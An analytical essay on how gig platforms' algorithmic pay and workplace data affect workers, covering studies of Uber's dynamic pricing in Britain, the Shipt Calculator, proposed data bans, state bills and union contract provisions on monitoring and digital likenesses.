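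In February 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. This could mean paying two drivers differently for the same trip, but it could also mean sending airport runs to drivers who like them.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) investigated how drivers' pay had changed in Britain. Uber used to base fares there on time and distance and take a fixed share, most recently 25%. It introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in early 2023 and had extended it to the whole country by that summer. It now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

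The researchers used Uber's records. British data protection law lets drivers request a copy of their data, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, made the requests for 258 volunteers. Each reply typically contained 40 to 45 files. Uber doesn't tell drivers its cut of individual trips, so the researchers used timestamps to match fares to payments and calculate it. The full dataset covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

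After inflation, Uber drivers earned less in the year after dynamic pricing was introduced than in the year before. Average pay fell by 14%, from £22.20 an hour to £19.06, when working time includes all the time a driver is logged in and available, as a British employment tribunal counted it. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger, which gives a fall of 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Drivers still had to pay for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of these amounts. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

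Uber has said that its share of fares has been stable for many years, and that averaged over a week, it never takes as much as the 47% reported in the press. The study partly supports this, since Uber's mean cut stayed at 25%. But its median cut rose to 29%, and it took a larger share of expensive fares. If Uber kept 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, for example, its average cut per trip would be 25%, but it would keep £13 of the £40, or 32.5%.

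This pattern helps explain how Uber could keep more money without raising its average cut. The amount it kept after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving. This increase is less certain than the fall in pay because the earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic. The paper also doesn't mention adjusting the comparison for the high inflation that followed.

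The study does not show that Uber pays drivers differently for identical trips, and one of its tests suggests that pay depends mostly on the trip itself. The researchers trained statistical models to predict pay from more than 60 features of each trip, such as distance and time of day. A model trained on 2022 data could not predict pay in 2023 at all, so drivers could no longer rely on what they had learned about good and bad jobs. But a model trained on 2023 data explained about 89% of the variation in pay in 2024. Because long trips pay so much more than short ones, the unexplained variation could still include personal adjustments of a pound or two. To find them, researchers would have to compare offers made to different drivers for the same trip at the same moment.

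The sample was also small compared with Uber's 100,000 British drivers, and the drivers who volunteered may already have been unhappy with the company. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed during the same period, so Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the whole fall in pay.

### Banning data collection

Dubal proposes data abolition, the position that the law should ban the collection of some worker data altogether. Data minimization, by contrast, accepts a company's stated purpose and lets it collect and use only the data it reasonably needs for that purpose. If Uber's purpose were to predict the lowest offer a driver would accept, minimization would let it collect her history of accepted and refused trips, because the prediction would require it. An abolitionist would object to the purpose itself, however accurate or secure the data were.

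Mateescu sees a case for bans where data is too sensitive or contributes to an exploitative relationship, where collecting it is itself harmful, or where the science behind its use is unsound. The AI Now Institute proposes several bans, including on emotion recognition at work and on monitoring in office bathrooms. Like Dubal, it would also outlaw algorithmic wage discrimination. It argues mainly that clear prohibitions put the burden on employers, whereas rights of access leave it with workers.

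To enforce a ban on personalized pay, a regulator would have to show how a secret formula treated particular drivers. A ban on holding the data behind that pay would be easier to check, because an employer would break the law simply by having the records. It would also affect much more than pay, since the same records often have other uses.

The strongest practical objection to abolition is that workers sometimes need the data collected about them. Binns and colleagues could measure the fall in drivers' pay only because Uber had kept years of trip records. The right to speed data in California's quota law is useless if the employer doesn't monitor speed, and a carer needs some record of her hours to claim unpaid wages. A narrower ban could meet much of this objection. It would forbid platforms to use a driver's past acceptances to set her pay, but require them to keep records of hours, fares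 and payments. A platform could still pay every driver more for a trip at three in the morning, because that premium would depend on the trip rather than the driver.

### Rules that employers can get around

New York City introduced a minimum hourly rate for app-based delivery workers in late 2023. Mateescu wrote a few months later that platforms had quickly undermined it by increasing surveillance and punishing workers for being slow.

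Hourly pay gives platforms a reason to push couriers to work faster. When a platform must pay $18 an hour, a 20-minute delivery costs it $6 and a 30-minute delivery costs $9, whereas a slow courier paid by the delivery costs it little extra. Uber, which went to court to block the rule, had warned that the rule would put couriers out of work and force the rest to deliver faster. From the platforms' side, some check on speed is also reasonable, as it would be for any employer paying by the hour.

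Mateescu is right that a minimum wage can make work more intense, but she gives no earnings figures, so her example doesn't show that couriers earned less. It does suggest that a wage rule for couriers needs limits on the pace of work similar to those in the warehouse laws, particularly because couriers work in traffic.

New York City's Local Law 144 has a different weakness. It requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias and to tell applicants about them, but it doesn't require a tool to pass the audit, so an employer can publish poor results and keep using the tool. Mateescu reports that civil rights groups criticize the audits for leaving out age and disability, and say that applicants learn little of use. Applicants can ask for an alternative to the tool, but the AI Now Institute points out that they may not do so for fear of seeming difficult.

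### State bills on automated management

In 2025 unions in California, Massachusetts and several other states backed much broader bills. According to Khan and Bernhardt's *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (2025), the bills covered firms of every size and independent contractors as well as employees. They also covered software that merely assists a human decision, which would close the gap in California's privacy rules. Many required notice to workers, a final decision by a human and a right of appeal, and some would have banned individualized wage setting and predictive profiling of workers.

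Supporters of these broad bills wanted to stop automated firings and the surveillance of union organizers. The technology industry lobbied hard against AI regulation in general and pressed Congress to override state laws. By November 2025 none of the broad bills had become law. The measures that passed mostly dealt with automation in particular jobs. Illinois, for instance, barred community colleges from replacing faculty with AI.

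California came closest when its legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act in September 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. He agreed that automated systems can harm workers but thought the bill restricted employers too broadly and required notice even for harmless tools. He also cited the state's forthcoming privacy regulations as a protection, though Khan and Bernhardt note that industry opposition had already weakened them.

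## Workers' own pay data and union bargaining

Workers can also gather their own data, which researchers call counter-data, to check or dispute an employer's account. The practice predates the software it is now used to challenge. Calacci and Pentland (2022) recount in *Bargaining with the Black-Box* that American unions in the mid-twentieth century reviewed the time studies employers used to set wages and wrote counter-reports. Even then, unions struggled to find staff with the technical training. Mateescu describes how, in 2020, Amazon warehouse workers pooled reports of Covid-19 infections to compare rates across sites.

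### The Shipt Calculator

Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, uses contractors known as shoppers, who collect and deliver orders through an app. Until 2020 it paid them $5 an order plus 7.5% of the order's value, so a $50 order earned $8.75 before any tip, and anyone could check the sum. Shipt then began moving shoppers to an unpublished formula, which shoppers called V2. The company said the new pay reflected the effort each order took. Many shoppers said they were earning less, but they had no way to test either claim.

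Some Shipt shoppers started asking colleagues for screenshots of their pay history and copying the figures into a spreadsheet by hand. This took hours, and the people who sent screenshots learned nothing about their own pay. The organizers and Coworker.org, a non-profit that supports workers' campaigns, turned to Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT. Together they built the Shipt Calculator, which worked by text message because many shoppers didn't own a computer.

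A shopper texted her screenshots to the Calculator, and software read the order value, pay, tip and date from each image. Once she had sent ten orders, she could ask for her average pay and what the old formula would have paid her. The app didn't show which formula had set a payment, but the researchers could work it out. The old formula would have paid $19.07 for one order worth $187.55. The shopper received $14, so the researchers classed it as a V2 order that had cost her about $5.

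After removing misread images and people with fewer than ten orders, Calacci and Pentland had 5,271 orders from 140 workers. V2 paid each worker $0.57 more per order on average, but 41% of them earned less than they would have under the old formula. Half of that 41% lost at least 10%.

Shipt's defence was compatible with these results. Its spokeswoman said in the Gizmodo article *Shipt’s ‘Effort-Based’ Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows* that the model took better account of driving time, busy periods and the number of items. She added that shoppers saw a pay range with a guaranteed minimum before accepting an order. The company also acknowledged that some orders would pay less, while average base pay stayed about the same. The Calculator also showed that the same people lost pay week after week.

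Calacci and Pentland suspect that something in V2 "punished certain shoppers". But the formula may simply reward effort, in which case someone who delivers expensive groceries over short distances would lose pay every week. The screenshots did not record driving time or the number of items, so they cannot rule this out. Shipt could have settled the question by publishing the formula.

Shipt also dismissed the findings as coming from very few, self-identified people, according to Modern Retail's *Shipt shoppers are the latest entrants in the growing gig workers rights* (2020). That is a fair objection to applying the 41% figure to Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000. Organizers recruited the volunteers, and shoppers with a grievance had more reason to join. But the objection does not undermine the evidence of pay cuts among the volunteers, because the researchers compared each payment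 with what the old formula would have paid for the same order.

Their estimates of hourly pay are much rougher. They calculated that 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage, counting a shift as the time between the day's first and last deliveries. That time includes breaks and any work for other apps, which makes hourly pay look lower. The figure also leaves out tips, which averaged about $10 an order, though about a quarter of orders had none. But it does not deduct shoppers' expenses, which makes pay look higher.

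### What the pay data changed

The organizers published early results on 15 October 2020, two days before a planned three-day refusal to take orders. Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020) drew on a larger, less filtered sample of 213 shoppers and found the same 41%. The shoppers demanded the old formula back, but Shipt had finished the switch two weeks earlier and stood by the new model. The data gave the campaign a number that newspapers could print and Shipt had to answer, but it didn't give shoppers a way to make the company negotiate.

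Minnesota later got more from Shipt by suing it in 2022 for allegedly misclassifying employees as contractors. In September 2025, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Ellison reaches settlement with Shipt over allegations of misclassification* (2025) that Shipt would pay the state $800,000 and improve working conditions. Shoppers' accounts of their most common difficulties shaped the terms. Willy Solis, one of the 2020 organizers, had hoped Shipt would have to make shoppers employees, but the settlement let the company keep classifying them as contractors, as WorkCompCentral reported in *Shipt to Pay $800,000 Settlement, Continue Classifying Workers as Contractors* (2025). The lawsuit concerned shoppers' legal status rather than the pay formula, so there is little reason to credit the Calculator with the settlement.

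Regulators may now examine the pay formulas themselves. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked Target, Uber, Delta and other companies how they use personal data to set individual prices and workers' pay, as Law360 reported in *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing*. A regulator can demand internal records that screenshots can't show, but an inquiry may not lead to a finding or a rule.

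Mateescu argues from cases like this that having data does not necessarily give workers the leverage to change anything, and that companies can dismiss workers' tools or shut them down. Her example of a shutdown is Para, an app that showed DoorDash drivers tip information that the company hid from them. Drivers used it to judge whether an order was worth taking. In 2021, during a strike over low pay and tips, DoorDash changed its code to block Para, which Mateescu says effectively killed the app.

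A delivery platform has a practical reason to hide tips, since drivers may not deliver an order if they can see that the tip is low. But when tips are hidden, drivers earn less on these orders without knowing which ones they are. DoorDash drivers also had reason to be suspicious. Calacci and Pentland note that the company had earlier used customers' tips to meet its own minimum pay guarantees, which led to a class action.

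Para was more useful than the Calculator in that it helped drivers before they accepted a job, but it was easier to block because it relied on information that DoorDash controlled and did not show. The Calculator read the pay history that Shipt already showed every shopper, so Shipt would have had to remove or redesign that history to stop it. The Uber pay study in Britain had more secure access to data than either tool, because the law required Uber to hand over its records.

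### Running a data collective

Projects that pool workers' data are often called worker data collectives. Mateescu co-authored *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability* (Hsieh, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a workshop of researchers, advocates and platform workers. Its questions for discussion are who should own and govern the data, how to keep workers' trust, how to protect their privacy while letting outsiders use the combined results, and how to keep such a project going. The paper doesn't test any answers, but the Calculator shows why each question matters.

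The screenshots posed a privacy risk because they could reveal some shoppers' entire income. The Calculator compared a shopper's pay with that of others in her city only if at least ten of them had registered. Workers could download their own records, but the researchers kept control of the full dataset, and Calacci and Pentland acknowledge that workers did not own it. That arrangement was workable while a university's ethics rules applied. A workers' group that took over the tool would need its own rules, including on what happens to the data if its organizers fall out.

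Keeping the project going was harder still. Nearly half of the contributors sent all their orders in a single day, so the Calculator provided more of a snapshot than an ongoing record of the workforce. By 2022 no workers' group had adopted it without researchers' help, because running it and analysing the results still took technical skill. In 2023 Mateescu cited Driver's Seat, a driver-owned cooperative that ride-hail drivers used to compare earnings, as a promising example. A year later, Hsieh and colleagues listed it as part of the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research project linked to Princeton. A union with paid staff and regular dues could support this kind of work for longer.

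### Privacy as an argument against organizing

Employers can also use privacy concerns against organizers. Amazon's posters about the Amazon Labor Union advised workers to protect their signatures, which mattered because American unions usually need signed cards from at least 30% of a workforce to get an official election. Workers may reasonably ask what a union will do with their details, but Amazon itself records its warehouse workers' activity scan by scan, and its grocery chain had scored its stores for the risk of unionization.

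Google's case is harder to judge. In 2019 it fired four employees who had been active in organizing, saying they had broken its data-security policies by searching for and distributing information "outside the scope of their jobs". Colleagues called the firings retaliation, and Mateescu points out that Google had begun working that year with a consulting firm to suppress organizing. Both accounts could be true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively. Mateescu does not report how Google treated other employees who had opened similar files, which would be the best evidence.

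Surveillance of organizing seems to have become more common. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) cites surveys of union organizers about private-sector elections. Organizers reported that employers used electronic tools to discourage organizing in 14% of elections in 1999–2003 and 32% in 2016–2021. Organizers may miss covert monitoring or suspect monitoring that isn't happening, but the increase is large. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power?*, a white paper written with the National Institute for Workers' Rights, calls the practice "algorithmic unionbusting" and argues that labour and privacy law have failed to keep up.

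In an October 2022 memo, the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed that the board presume an employer had broken labour law if its monitoring and management practices, taken as a whole, would tend to deter a reasonable employee from organizing. The employer could answer that its practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need. Even if that need outweighed employees' rights, the employer would normally have to tell employees what technology it used, why, and what it did with the information.

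This test would have covered tools like Whole Foods' map without proof that managers had spied on a particular meeting. But a general counsel's memo only guides the agency's lawyers, and the test would have become law only if the board had adopted it in a case. Abruzzo's acting successor, William Cowen, rescinded the memo in February 2025. The older ban on spying on union activity remains, so an employer can still get in trouble for photographing a picket line, but the limits on analysing ordinary personnel data are much less certain.

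### What union contracts say about data

Workers with a recognized union can negotiate contract limits on how their employer collects and uses data. Mateescu reports that the Teamsters, who represent drivers at the parcel company UPS, won rules that managers can't discipline a worker based on data alone and that UPS must tell workers what data it collects. In its 2023 negotiations, the union also sought advance warning of new technology such as driverless vehicles.

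If a van's tracker shows a 20-minute stop with no delivery, then under the rule Mateescu describes, a supervisor would need other evidence before punishing the driver, who might have been helping a customer or waiting at a locked gate. The company can keep its tracker, and the driver doesn't need to understand the software to defend himself. He also has a union to argue his case, unlike a Californian who files a privacy request alone.

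Hertel-Fernandez had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,634 union members in January and February 2025 to find out how many have protections of this kind. It asked whether their contracts required employers to do any of six things, such as giving notice of new monitoring tools, limiting what data they collect, or letting workers dispute decisions based on the data.

| Members' answers about their contracts | Share |
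|---|---|
| At least one of the six provisions | 38% |
| Notice of new tools | 23% |
| An explanation of how the employer will use data | 18% |
| A right to correct data | 12% |
| Don't know | 42% |

Because so many members didn't know, the share with some protection could be anywhere from 38% to 80%, even if everyone else answered correctly. Hertel-Fernandez did not check the answers against the contracts. He argues that members' beliefs matter anyway because they affect how people behave at work. This is reasonable, since a driver who has never heard of a right to dispute his data is unlikely to use it.

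Members with contracts from 2021 or earlier were more likely to report at least one protection (51%) than those whose unions had bargained in 2024 or 2025 (36%). This is surprising, since monitoring has been spreading, and it is a reason to treat the answers with caution. Older contracts may really be stronger, but only 158 respondents had one, and some may have mistaken a general clause on technology for a specific right over data.

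In the survey, members were about 7 percentage points more likely to report such a provision if their union had prepared to strike during its last negotiations, and the difference was similar if it had invited them to bargaining sessions. Both patterns held after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for industry, union and members' backgrounds. They don't prove cause and effect, since a well-organized union may be better at preparing to strike, involving members, winning provisions and telling members what it won. Still, they fit Mateescu's view that leverage comes from organization.

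Members who reported rights to notice, explanation, access or correction were also more likely to say that they had meaningful input into technology at work, but members who reported limits on data collection were not. This appears to favour the disclosure rights that Dubal and the AI Now Institute consider weak. But the survey measured members' sense of influence, and a contract that keeps cameras out of a break room may work without making anyone feel influential. About a quarter of all members said that they understood the tracking tools at their workplace but had no real say over technology there.

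Retail workers report above-average monitoring, but union members in retail were among the least likely to say their contracts had terms about it.

### Actors' and models' digital likenesses

Film actors bargained over more personal data, their digital likenesses and voices. A major issue in the 2023 strike by their union, SAG-AFTRA, was studios' attempts to use work contracts to gain ownership of this data, from which they could generate new performances. The agreement that ended the strike requires studios to get an actor's consent for a digital replica, give a reasonably specific description of how they will use it, and pay for its use. Before the settlement, Mateescu had suggested that such bargaining could set an example for the fashion industry, where brands were beginning to try out AI-generated models.

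Fashion models could not bargain the same way because they generally work as independent contractors through management companies and have no union that can strike against the whole industry as SAG-AFTRA did. In New York, they got similar terms from the legislature. Under the state's Fashion Workers Act, in force since June 2025, management companies and their clients need a model's clear written consent to create or use her digital replica. The consent must set out the scope, purpose, pay and duration of the use. A management company must get this consent separately from the contract under which it represents her.

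Her suggestion therefore fits the terms of the actors' deal better than the way they won it. The difference matters for models because the act makes a company state a rate of pay but does not set one, so a model who is short of work may accept very little. A union could bargain for a minimum rate. Consent also does not protect models from losing work to a synthetic model that copies no identifiable person. Another New York law, signed in December 2025, requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers but does not ban their use.

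### Whether data distracts from weak unions

Some critics think the focus on data misses the main problem. Mateescu cites a study of British union members, who saw the turn to data rights partly as a sign of weakening labour relations and a political culture hostile to unions. Lina Dencik, who co-wrote the study, has warned against focusing on technology at the expense of the power relations behind it. A right to inspect the pay formula won't make up for a union being too weak to stop an employer from cutting pay.

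American figures support the objection. The Economic Policy Institute reports that about 10% of workers belong to a union, although 43% of non-union workers say they would vote for one. This gap suggests that a campaign to make joining a union easier could do more for workers than any particular clause about data.

Mateescu concedes most of this, writing that data is secondary to institutional power and may be a small part of the problem where unions are weak. But she also sees it as one dimension of the older struggle over who controls work, because employers use data to shut workers out of decisions and concentrate power. On this view, a union that left data to the employer would make its other work harder, because it would have to recruit in stores that management had already ranked by risk and argue about pay without knowing how the company set it.

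Mateescu's answer is most persuasive for workers who can't simply choose a union instead. Federal law does not protect independent contractors' right to unionize, so as long as Shipt's shoppers had that status, they could not have forced the company to bargain even if all of them had voted to. They therefore gave up no legal right to bargain by collecting screenshots.
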